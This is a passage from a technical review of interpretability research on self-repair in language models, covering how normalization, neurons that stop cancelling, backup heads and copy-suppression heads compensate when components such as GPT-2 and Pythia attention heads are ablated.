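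They also compared two ways of computing a head's direct effect on 1,000 text sequences. The usual shortcut holds the divisor fixed, while the exact calculation lets it change. In the original GPT-2 small, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. Baroni and colleagues regard this difference as an error in the shortcut. Much of it would count as self-repair under the definition above, so whether normalization "repairs" anything depends partly on how self-repair is defined.

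Ahmad and colleagues report a much smaller role for normalization. They replaced the activity of one or two neurons that signal whether a statement is true with the activity from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, then measured how much later neurons changed. In the three models they audited, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in one prominent neuron per model. This is compatible with the 30% figure. Their intervention replaces a signal with its opposite, so the stream need not shrink, and they acknowledge that rescaling occurs when an experimenter deletes a component. They also explain changes in individual neurons, whereas the rescaling Rushing and Nanda describe acts on everything in the stream at once.

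### Neurons that stop cancelling

In models where MLP layers follow the ablated head, another kind of self-repair comes from the erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in whole layers. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. Ablating the early component also removes the later one's response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The early component's direct effect was $x$, so self-repair is $0.7x$. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. No component takes over the ablated component's function, unlike in the name puzzle, where some backup heads began to copy the right name.

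They traced this to individual neurons in the last MLP layer. In Pythia-160M they ablated head 10.11, which sits just before that layer. For each of the 2% of tokens where the layer repaired the most, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Usually that neuron had been lowering the right token's logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole often raised the same logit strongly, so these neurons are easy to miss in the layer's total.

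A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 and looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. On more than 40% of them, a single neuron, out of 11,008 in the layer, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

That figure needs care, because the largest of thousands of changes will be big even if most of them are noise. The paper also notes that many neurons shift slightly in opposite directions and cancel out, so the top few can add up to more than the whole layer's repair. Roughly 60% of the neurons barely change and the other 40% change a little. In Pythia-410M, it takes about 1,000 of the 4,096 neurons to cover half of the total movement. In Llama-7B, only the top neuron was typically lowering the correct token's logit to begin with, so anti-erasure explains the other leading neurons less well.

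There also isn't a fixed set of repair neurons. For head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired most on each of the most-repaired tokens. No neuron ranked in the top ten on more than 16% of these tokens. The same neurons tended to recur within a prompt but not across prompts, possibly because each neuron suppresses a particular group of related words and so only matters when one of those words is likely.

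### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found similar compensation in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. It ranked heads by how much they directly favour the right answer over a distractor, then set the outputs of more and more of them to zero. At each step, the model did better than it would have if the other components hadn't responded. The paper divides this difference into weaker suppression by later components, larger contributions from the remaining ones, and a term for the final normalization, which broadly matches the mechanisms above. It also tested quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision and weakens heads without switching them off. The model again did better than the no-response estimate at every setting, so compensation doesn't depend on the unusual state that a deleted head creates.

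*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports something like erasure between neighbouring layers in ordinary use. The researchers ran about 100,000 tokens through models from seven families. For each pair of layers, they computed the cosine similarity of what the two layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 in five of the families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), and some pairs reached −0.4. For layers further apart, the similarity was mostly near zero or slightly positive.

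They then scaled a layer's output up or down in the input to the next layer. The next layer opposed the output more strongly when it was doubled and less strongly when it was shrunk, and the change was close to linear. When they removed the output altogether, the next layer's output pointed the same way as the missing one, especially in the early layers. This resembles anti-erasure followed by slight backup. Patrawala and colleagues caution that full removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in practice, and that this same-direction response may have a different cause from the opposition seen under scaling. Their measure also concerns the whole vector a layer writes, whereas self-repair concerns the correct token's logit. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models showed no such opposition between neighbouring layers, yet GPT-2 repairs itself, so this can't be the only source of self-repair.

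The response is also gradual in GPT-2 small. When Gong and colleagues turned the name mover heads down in steps, the backup heads' output grew steadily, reaching 15% above normal once the name movers were off.

*Accordion* (2026), which runs some of a model's layers a second time, provides a less direct comparison. Removing the second-pass output of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 0.02465, but removing all three together raised it by only 0.00807. For the spaced layers 7, 11 and 15, the sum (0.01632) and the joint effect (0.01649) nearly agreed. With the backup heads in GPT-2 small, by contrast, removing everything together did more harm than the separate results predicted. One reading is that neighbouring layers adjust to each other, so that removing one leaves the next correcting something that is no longer there. *Accordion* does not draw this conclusion,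 and says the mismatch by itself does not identify a compensation mechanism.

Researchers have also begun to look for self-repair in much smaller models. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) measures it as the largest average rise in any later layer's contribution after an earlier layer is set to zero, and tracks this score while toy models train (see "Which of these effects appear in small trained networks").

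### What ablation can still tell us

Researchers often ablate a component to measure its importance. If later computation makes up for most of the lost effect, the estimate is too low, and it isn't clear what the right estimate would be. A head with a large direct effect and no total effect could be important but have later components that compensate for its loss, or the model could always cancel its contribution. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that wrote the answer is responsible for it, or the circuits that would have written it otherwise. Measuring direct effects doesn't settle the matter either, because a late MLP may undo part of what a layer writes.

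Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery still partly works despite self-repair. A rough measure of importance is enough to identify which components belong in a circuit, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest. If a head adds 2 to the logit and 70% of that is repaired, ablating the head still lowers the logit by 0.6, which stands out if most heads contribute a few hundredths.

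Borderline components are hard to classify because repair varies so much between heads. Suppose the cut-off is 0.2. A head that adds 0.5 and is 70% repaired shows a drop of 0.15 and gets left out, while a head that adds 0.3 and isn't repaired stays in. Repair can also be complete on a narrow set of prompts, and then even a major head is missing from the results. Some automated methods remove components one at a time, always choosing by total effect. After the first few removals, these methods are measuring a network that has already responded to the earlier ones.

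Some repair may come from the ablation itself, which puts the network into internal states that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda recommend limiting this in several ways:

- Avoid zero ablation, which changes the size of the residual stream the most. In one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, where only normalization could respond, it sometimes raised the right logit even though the head had been helping.
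- Hold the normalization scale at its original value while ablating. In the worked example, the head would then cost the full 0.5 instead of 0.21.
- Use path patching instead of replacing a head's output everywhere.

These precautions help with heads that write directly to the output, the only heads whose repair the definition captures. In the name puzzle, the S-inhibition heads matter because they steer the name movers, so a measure based on direct effects would mostly miss any repair of that steering. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to be repaired at all.

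## Why other components compensate

Gradient descent adjusts a language model's weights to predict text better while every component is working. Ordinary training would therefore never strengthen a head that helped only when another head was missing. Compensation must be either a by-product of something that improves the intact model's predictions or a result of the ablation itself.

### Dropout and damaged inputs

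Dropout is an exception, because switching off random units rewards spare copies. It may account for some of the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla repairs itself and Google DeepMind trained it without dropout. ("Which of these effects appear in small trained networks" covers dropout in small networks.)

Compensation might also come from training on damaged text. Training data contain misspellings and missing words, so a model might learn to work around gaps in its input and then use the same mechanisms when a head is removed. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied recovery from damaged inputs in two small transformers and five language models. They trained the small transformers, which have attention heads but no MLPs, only on clean number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, then erased or replaced some of the numbers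 and asked for the next one. The larger network, with 10 layers, still gave the right answer half the time with 40% of the numbers corrupted. After extra training on sequences with half the numbers corrupted, it could tolerate 90%, and its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed (0.997 against 0.999).

Researchers traced the recovery by restoring clean activations in the corrupted run, one position at a time. In the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By layers 3 and 4 the intact positions mattered more, and in the last layers nearly all of the effect was at the position that makes the prediction. The language models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task.

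This doesn't explain why training would produce self-repair. The small networks recovered from corrupted sequences without being trained on such damage, and the surviving numbers in a regular sequence are usually enough to work out the rule. In the experiment closest to self-repair, Garg and Beck removed 4, 6 or all 8 heads of one layer, and accuracy on corrupted sequences stayed close to normal on average. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether other heads compensated or the removed heads were redundant. Garg and Beck also treat recovery from corrupted inputs as a separate problem from compensation for ablated components.

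### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer updates the residual stream to reduce the error in the stream's current guess at the final output. For example, an early component might write a signal that a name needs copying. The first head able to copy the name would do so and write a second signal that the task is done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the first signal remains but the second is missing, so a capable head in a later layer copies the name instead. Training would favor this arrangement because it improves the intact model's guess, and compensation for ablated heads would be a side effect.

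To test for such a mark, Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output, added it to the residual stream that the head reads, and ran the model again. For head 21.1 of GPT-2 Medium, the more of the output they added, the more the head's direct effect shrank. They call such heads self-repressing. The hypothesis predicts self-repression, but other heads are self-reinforcing, meaning that their direct effect grows, and some show a mixture of both.

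The backup heads in GPT-2 small fit the idea too. They sometimes copy names in ordinary text even when nothing is ablated. When Rushing and Nanda gave these heads the residual stream that the name movers read, the heads also began to copy names in the puzzle. This shows that both groups respond to the same signal. However, the transplant amounts to zero-ablating every layer in between, so the experiment itself relies on ablation, whose effects it is meant to explain.

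The apparent lack of repair for induction heads and previous token heads is also evidence against the hypothesis. The S-inhibition heads in the name puzzle belong to a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before, and a later layer can't easily run the whole chain again. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, while others are too complex or demanding for several layers to repeat. If so, iterative inference would explain repair for simple late steps, such as copying a name, but much less about other steps.

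### Activations outside the normal range

Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair was intentional. Repair by normalization made them doubt this, and other cases may also be accidental results of the unnatural states that ablation creates.

Compensation also occurs under quantization, which limits how much this can explain. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reduced the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4-bit precision. The heads' direct contribution to the right name fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The paper deliberately used a poor rounding scheme, though, so the disturbance wasn't mild. Ahmad and colleagues ran a cleaner test, changing a component only within the range it covers on real inputs.

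### Opposition already present in the intact model

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components always oppose a signal in proportion to its strength, so they oppose it less when an experimenter removes it. On this view, the components aren't reacting to the ablation itself. The effect is the anti-erasure described in the previous section, with the added claim that one simple rule gives the size of the response.

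The experiments used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The model reads a statement and answers "True" or "False". Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs only in the claimed fact, and the score is how far the right verdict's logits exceed the wrong verdict's. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, account for 53% to 57% of this margin.

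Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activity on a statement and $a(x')$ its activity on the twin. Their midpoint is $m$, and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. A dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

On this scale, 1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is the twin's, and 0 is the midpoint, which carries no signal.

Suppose the neuron's activity is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its twin. Then $m = 4$, $\Delta = -4$ and $a(\lambda) = 4 + 2\lambda$. Zero ablation sets the activity to 0, which is a dose of $\lambda = -2$, past both "no signal" ($\lambda = 0$) and the opposite answer ($\lambda = -1$). For a pair with activities of 6 and 5, zero ablation gives a dose of −11. Replacing the activity with an average of 4 gives a dose of 0 for the first pair and −3 for the second. An experimenter who means to delete the signal may therefore reverse it and make it several times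 stronger, by an amount that changes from prompt to prompt. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements gives a dose near 1 or −1 with about equal probability, depending on whether the donor is of the same kind or the opposite kind. This variation in dose could cause some of the noise in earlier measurements of self-repair.

Next, they measured what each later unit $r$ contributes. They replaced its activity with its activity on the twin statement, with the core dosed in both runs, and recorded how much of the margin disappeared. Call this $E_r$. The proposed law is

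$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The constant $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope $\gamma_r$ is how much of the core's signal reaches the verdict through the unit. As the signal weakens, the contribution of a unit with a positive slope (a relay) falls, and that of a unit with a negative slope (a counterweight) rises.

Neuron 8,773 in layer 31 of Mistral has $\text{own} = -0.39$ and $\gamma = -0.40$. In the intact model it lowers the margin by 0.79. With the core at dose 0, it lowers the margin by only 0.39, and with the signal reversed it has almost no effect. Someone who only deleted the core would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might call this self-repair, although the neuron's slope does not change.

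### How well the dose law holds up

Ahmad and colleagues chose the units to test from the weights alone, by looking for neurons and attention directions that promote or suppress words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong". The core could affect 81 of these units. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of the 81, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The abstract describes these 68 as following the law, but the test measured only the slope, not whether the response was linear. The ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how the units were chosen.

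They fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contribution at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% of the variance there for Mistral, 80% for Gemma and about 90% for Llama and Qwen. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the squared error, so the straight line is only a good approximation to a smooth response. It fits poorly beyond −1, where the response flattens. Still, the result is evidence against a unit that stays idle until the signal is nearly gone and then switches on, because its response would bend where it switched on.

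Slopes also tend to be larger in units whose read directions align more closely with the direction the core writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This alignment doesn't predict the slopes' sign. Versions of the models without instruction tuning show the same response, so it must arise during pretraining.

The study covers one true/false task, measured at one answer position. To test the law elsewhere, Ahmad and colleagues applied it to the name puzzle in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of the heads they tested lie in later layers, where the core can affect them. Seven of these followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, which lowers the right name's logit in the intact model, had by far the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Head 11.10 also lowers that logit. Its response was curved but became nearly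 straight once they controlled 10.7 along with the core.

This is good evidence that counterweights exist, but weaker evidence that backup heads are counterweights. Four of the backups copy the right name much as the name movers do. One of them, 9.0, is in the same layer as the core, so the core's output can't affect it. The other three have the flattest slopes of the ten, −0.004 for 10.1, −0.012 for 10.6 and −0.018 for 10.10, and the first two can't be distinguished from zero. The swap may be unable to trigger these heads. It replaces one name's signal with the other's and keeps whatever the two have in common, so if the name movers also write a signal that the copying is finished, as iterative inference suggests, the swap leaves that signal in place at every dose.

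A negative slope also doesn't have to mean opposition. Name mover 10.0 has a slope of −0.05, although it writes the right name in the intact model. In Mistral, the fitted line for one direction in attention head 22.20 gives a contribution of +0.22 in the intact model and +0.30 once the signal is gone. That unit helps in both cases and helps more when the core fails, which is close to what most people would mean by a backup. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out components that are uncoupled from the core in the intact model and become active only under ablation.

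### Normalization: 4.5% or 30%?

Ahmad and colleagues' figure for the role of normalization is 4.5%, while Rushing and Nanda's is 30%. The figures differ partly because Ahmad and colleagues swapped a signal, whereas Rushing and Nanda removed it. The outcome measure also matters, because Ahmad and colleagues used the difference between two logits, which rescaling affects much less than a single logit. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* combines deletion with a logit difference on the name puzzle. Normalization restored between 1% and 15% of the ablated heads' contribution, depending on the model, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome measure.

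### Recruited heads, and repair by model size

The three parts into which *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* divides repair add up exactly. Let $D$ be the direct contribution lost from the ablated heads and $H$ the fall in the logit difference that reaches the output. Then

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

Copy-suppression heads lower the logit of a word that earlier layers already predict, and $R$, the release of suppression, is how much less they subtract. $B$ is the change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, which the study calls the backup response, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalization. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten heads that contributed most to the correct name led to 0.97 logits of repair, with 0.32 from release, 0.51 from the backup response and 0.14 from normalization.

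Release can raise the logit difference by at most the amount that the copy-suppression heads lower it in the intact model, which is 0.41 in GPT-2 XL. The backup response has no such limit, and it was at least twice as large as release once the researchers had removed twenty or more heads.

They then compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, using 2,000 new name-puzzle prompts. They adjusted the ablation in each model to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution:

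| Model | Removed ($D$) | Release ($R$) | Backup response ($B$) | Normalization ($N$) | Fall at the output ($H$) | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
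| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models more than made up for the loss, while the two largest repaired about a third of it. Most of this drop in repair occurs between 1.4B and 2.8B. The source of the repair also changes from model to model. Release accounts for most of it at 410M and none at 1B, where the copy-suppression heads subtract slightly more after the ablation, so no single mechanism explains repair even within one family of models on one task. Repair also declined with size when the damage came from 4-bit weights in the heads that retrieve the name, rather than from deletion. The share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% at 410M to 91% at 12B, and in Meta's OPT models it rose from 41% at 125M to 98% at 6.7B.

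To test whether the response mattered, the researchers also held the heads that had responded most at their normal output, so that they couldn't adjust to the damage. Harm rose in every model, by between 0.10 and 0.84 logits. In Pythia-12B it rose by 0.30, although the net response of all the remaining attention heads other than the copy-suppression heads was only 0.07. The responding set there has 34 heads, and their changes may partly cancel one another. In Pythia-1B, a single head accounted for nearly all of the response, yet blocking it increased the harm by only 0.10 logits. When the researchers blocked the copy-suppression heads too, the whole deficit reached the output, so those heads had apparently been compensating for the blocked one.

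Another test separates the two kinds of response. The researchers removed the ablated heads' output only from the input to selected later heads, leaving it in place everywhere else. The copy-suppression heads still suppressed less, as expected if they normally counteract that output. The backup heads, which had contributed more after the full ablation, barely changed their contribution or slightly reduced it. They must therefore respond to changes that reach them through other components.

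This is the best evidence so far that some heads are recruited and not merely released, but it doesn't contradict the dose law, which also counts indirect routes. It can't show whether the backups respond in proportion or only past some threshold. The response that Gong and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small was gradual, which seems to fit a proportional response better than a threshold. But as a group, those backups were already helping the right name before the ablation, not opposing it.

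*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also suggests why training would produce suppression at all. When the model's prediction is read off after each layer, the right name's lead over the wrong one rises above its final value and then falls back in the four smaller Pythia models, but keeps growing to the last layer in the two largest. Smaller models may overshoot and learn suppression as a correction, which would leave them with more suppression to release when an early head fails. Pythia-410M's copy-suppression heads remove about 1.1 logits in the intact model, compared with 0.2 in Pythia-12B. In four models with usable training checkpoints, overshoot and suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but the researchers did not intervene on either. The overshoot also depends on the comparison. Measured against the average of all other tokens instead of the wrong name, the right name's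 lead peaks at the final layer in all six models.

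## Attention heads that suppress copying

In the name puzzle, heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small attend to the right name and lower its logit. Training would not normally produce heads that only make predictions worse, so these two must be useful on other text. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (*Copy Suppression*, 2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, and found that it mainly lowers the logits of words that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the context. They call heads that mostly reduce the model's confidence in particular words *negative heads*.

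### How lowering the right answer can reduce the loss

The sentence "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war", but the layers before head 10.7 favour "love". The head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing ablated the head, and the model continued with "love".

The head also suppresses "Mary" in the name puzzle, but copying gives the right answer in every sentence of that puzzle, so the head always looks harmful there.

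Suppose the correct next word is "war", but the logit for "love" is 1 higher, and the head lowers the logit for "love" by 2. Ignoring all other words, the loss falls from 1.31 to 0.31. Suppose instead that the correct word is "Mary", its logit is 4 higher than the logit for "John", and the head lowers it by 2. The loss rises from 0.02 to 0.13. The head reduces the loss by 1.00 in the first case and increases it by 0.11 in the second, so if text consisted only of these two cases, the head would lower the average loss as long as the copied word was wrong more than about one time in ten.

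The real head, 10.7, has a similar trade-off. McDougall and colleagues found that it lowers the loss on average but worsens almost as many predictions as it improves. Most of the reduction in loss comes from the head's direct effect on the logits.

### The three steps

McDougall and colleagues describe copy suppression as follows:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the context ("love").
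2. The head attends from the current position ("and") back to the earlier occurrence of that word.
3. The head writes to the residual stream in a direction that lowers the word's logit.

To see how often this happens, they sampled from the 5% of predictions on which the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the context was among the ten most likely predictions just before the head, was one of the two words the head attended to most, and was among the ten words the head lowered most. These conditions held for 80% of the sample. In one example, after the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", the model is inclined to repeat "Adobe", and the head lowers it in favour of "passwords".

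### Evidence from the weights

An attention head's weights form two circuits. The QK (query–key) circuit determines how much the head attends to each earlier position, and the OV (output–value) circuit determines what the head writes when it attends there. We can turn each circuit into a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary.

Each column of the OV table lists how much the head would change the logit of every token if it attended only to one particular token. The diagonal entry is the effect on that token itself. If the head suppresses copying, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is one of the ten most negative out of about 50,000, and for 98.86% it is in the most negative 5%. The exceptions are mostly function words such as "of", "the" and "their". Similarly, on real text, when the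 head put more than 10% of its attention on a word, that word was among the ten it lowered most in 78.24% of cases.

Each row of the QK table represents a token the model is currently predicting, each column a token in the context, and each entry the head's attention score for that pair. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for 95.72% of tokens, so when the model is predicting "love", an earlier "love" in the context usually gets the highest score.

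A head that only matched identical tokens might produce a similar table, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them as outputs. To test this simpler explanation, McDougall and colleagues replaced the prediction in each row with the model's internal representation of the token as an input. The diagonal stood out much less, which suggests that the head responds to what the model is predicting and not just to the current word.

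### How much of the head this explains

Tables built from single tokens could miss much of what the head does on real text, so McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained.

The ablation kept the head's output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that position, and replaced the rest with averages. From the output it kept, it preserved only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. In the example, the head can still lower the logit of "love" by attending to "love", but it can do nothing else.

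They measured the damage with the KL divergence $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect removed}}}$$

with both divergences averaged over OpenWebText. The result is 76.9%. On the 1% of predictions where removing the head matters most, it is 88.1%.

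The remaining 23.1% seems to come mostly from the output side. Restricting only the attention keeps 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only the output keeps 81.1%. Part of the loss is probably suppression of related words, some of which the ablation removes because it keeps only the direction of the attended word. When the head attends to "prisons", it may suppress "prison" more than "prisons". In 42% of the cases McDougall and colleagues examined, the attended word was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't the most suppressed. In 90% of those, the most suppressed word was a close relative of the attended word, such as a plural or a capitalized form.

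The 76.9% also depends on the measure. Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the average absolute change in loss per token. The test is fairly lenient, since many late heads that aren't negative heads keep more than half of their effect under the same restrictions, though none keeps as much as head 10.7.

McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly. The 76.9% test uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps, rather than predicting them. When they recomputed the attention using only the directions of the predicted words, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding the directions of related words and a learned adjustment for each token raised this to 61%. Even in the name puzzle, the part of the name movers' output that doesn't point towards the right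 name contributes slightly more to the head's attention than the part that does. McDougall and colleagues don't know what the first part represents.

### The negative heads' share of self-repair

Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, which fits the counterweight role that Ahmad and colleagues found for 10.7. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference before ($x_c$) and after ($y_c$). A component's share of the self-repair is

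$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum runs over all later components. The two negative heads account for 39%.

To check that copy suppression was the cause, they replaced the signal from the name movers to the negative heads with its value on sentences that use unrelated names. Both heads normally attend more to the right name than to the first mention of the wrong one, but the replacement shrank this gap to 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10.

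The negative heads also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has lowered a word's logit, the model predicts that word less strongly, so 11.10 suppresses it less. Ablating 10.7 therefore makes 11.10 suppress more.

The backup heads work differently, as a comparison of the two groups shows:

| | When name movers predict a name | Effect of attending to that name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to it more | Lower its logit |
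| Backup heads | Attend to it less | Raise its logit |

Ablating the name movers therefore reduces suppression and increases copying, and both effects raise the right name's score. But the two groups of heads seem to respond to different signals. When McDougall and colleagues removed the right name's direction from the change reaching the later heads, most of the backup heads responded about as before. This fits the iterative inference hypothesis, although the researchers did not identify the signal that the backup heads respond to.

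### Why training might produce negative heads

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories, which they call speculative:

- **Overconfidence.** Raising an already high probability gains little if the prediction is right and costs a lot if it is wrong, so it pays to hold back. Head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, while most other heads increase it.
- **Naive copying.** Most words become more likely once a text has used them, so early layers may learn to copy indiscriminately. Negative heads could then remove the copies that don't fit.
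- **Shared matrices.** Because GPT-2 uses one matrix for input and output, a token's own vector in the stream raises the chance that the model repeats it immediately. Negative heads could cancel this.

All three theories are consistent with the head's weak suppression of function words. The third can't fully explain copy suppression, because Pythia models have separate input and output matrices and still show a weaker form of it. Pythia models were also trained without dropout, so copy suppression doesn't depend on dropout.

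The second theory is a reason to look at when suppression develops. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) tracked copy-suppression heads in Pythia models and found that they form in roughly the same period as induction heads, but at varying speeds and strengths. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the name puzzle in Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B and found that all three models prefer the repeated name ("John") for a period early in training. At its worst point, after 2,000 training steps, Pythia-160M chooses the right name only 32% of the time, although its loss on ordinary text keeps falling. Nine other 160M models with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights also fell below chance.

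At this stage, a group of heads is already copying the repeated name. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first mention of that name with another name in the information these heads copy, the heads promoted the other name instead. The head that will later do the most to suppress "John" is still almost inactive, with less than 1% of its attention on the second "John", compared with 85% a thousand steps later and 93% at the end of training.

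Copying only this head's final weights into the early model raised the logit difference in Pythia-160M from −0.75 to +0.85. The finished model reaches +3.79, so this closed 35% of the gap between the early and finished models. The same change closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

This is good evidence that copying comes before suppression, but only partial support for the theory. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why the order holds, but suggest that suppression may become useful only once something has been copied. Their suppressing head also differs from 10.7. It lowers the *wrong* name's score in the finished model, and they selected it for how much it helps with the puzzle. They did not test whether its attention depends on what the model is predicting.

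### Suppression in larger models

McDougall and colleagues repeated the QK test on every head of GPT-2 Medium. Two heads stood out, and both are among the three that most lower the score of the right name in the puzzle. The researchers say they have no mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models. Later studies have found many components in these models that lower the scores of particular answers, but most of the evidence concerns the direction of the effect, not what triggers it.

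The closest match comes from experiments with false statements, using prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". The model can either repeat the false answer or give the true one. Earlier work had suggested that certain heads favour the truth by suppressing falsehoods. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B by multiplying the heads' attention to the stated answer. In GPT-2 small, multiplying this attention by ten in heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the number of true answers from 412 to 5,274 out of 10,000.

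The experimenters then put the *true* answer in the first sentence. At ten times the normal attention, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time, compared with nearly always before. The heads therefore suppress whatever word they attend to, true or false, rather than targeting falsehoods. This confirms the third step of copy suppression in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. It doesn't test the second step, because the experimenters set the attention by hand.

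Much of the gain in true answers comes from copying. With the heads boosted, GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time when the subject's name contained it, as in "Microsoft Office", and 23% of the time otherwise. The heads' roles also vary with the topic. For example, one head in Pythia-6.9B favours the false word when the answer is a place and the true word when it is a language.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, could not find heads in Llama 3.1 8B as specialized as the two negative heads in GPT-2 small. Boosting those two heads fivefold raised GPT-2 small's share of true answers from 5% to 46%, but boosting the two strongest candidates in Llama by the same factor raised Llama's share only from 15% to 22%. Suppression might be spread over more heads in Llama, or the method, which measures each head's direct effect on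 the logits, may have missed the important ones.

Negation also requires a model to avoid an obvious answer. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced the outputs of five selected heads in Gemma 3 12B with their outputs from the prompt without the negation. This undid 21.4% of the negation's effect on the model's preference between the original answer and its alternative, compared with 2.1% for random heads. Restoring only what one head, 31.13, reads from the answer's own tokens made the original answer about 14% more probable. This head therefore lowers the probability of an answer it reads from the context, but only comparing prompts with and without the negation shows when it does so.

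*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that attention layers in the middle of the network suppress words related to the negated answer. When that answer is "Europe", these words include "europe" and "Europeans", similar to the related words that head 10.7 suppresses. The same layers promote an alternative answer more often than they suppress the original.

A model also has to avoid repeating itself when a question has several answers. According to *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), attention heads and MLPs both suppress answers that the model has already given. This resembles copy suppression, but most of the heads also promote new answers, so the suppression doesn't depend on a few dedicated negative heads like head 10.7.

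Other cases of suppression have no clear link to copying. When Qwen and LLaMA models count the letters in a word, their late layers lower the probability of the correct count, even though earlier layers contain the information needed to get it right. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) traces this to a few late components, including a final MLP that removes about 7.5% of the probability mass on the correct answer. These components resemble copy-suppression heads only in that they lower a token's score, and here the suppression causes errors.

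Some neurons also suppress words. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. In all of them, neurons that promote particular groups of words become more common in the second half of the network, until neurons that suppress such groups abruptly outnumber them near the end. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) found the same concentration of suppression neurons in the final layers of every model it examined. Both results describe the neurons' outputs and don't show what activates them.

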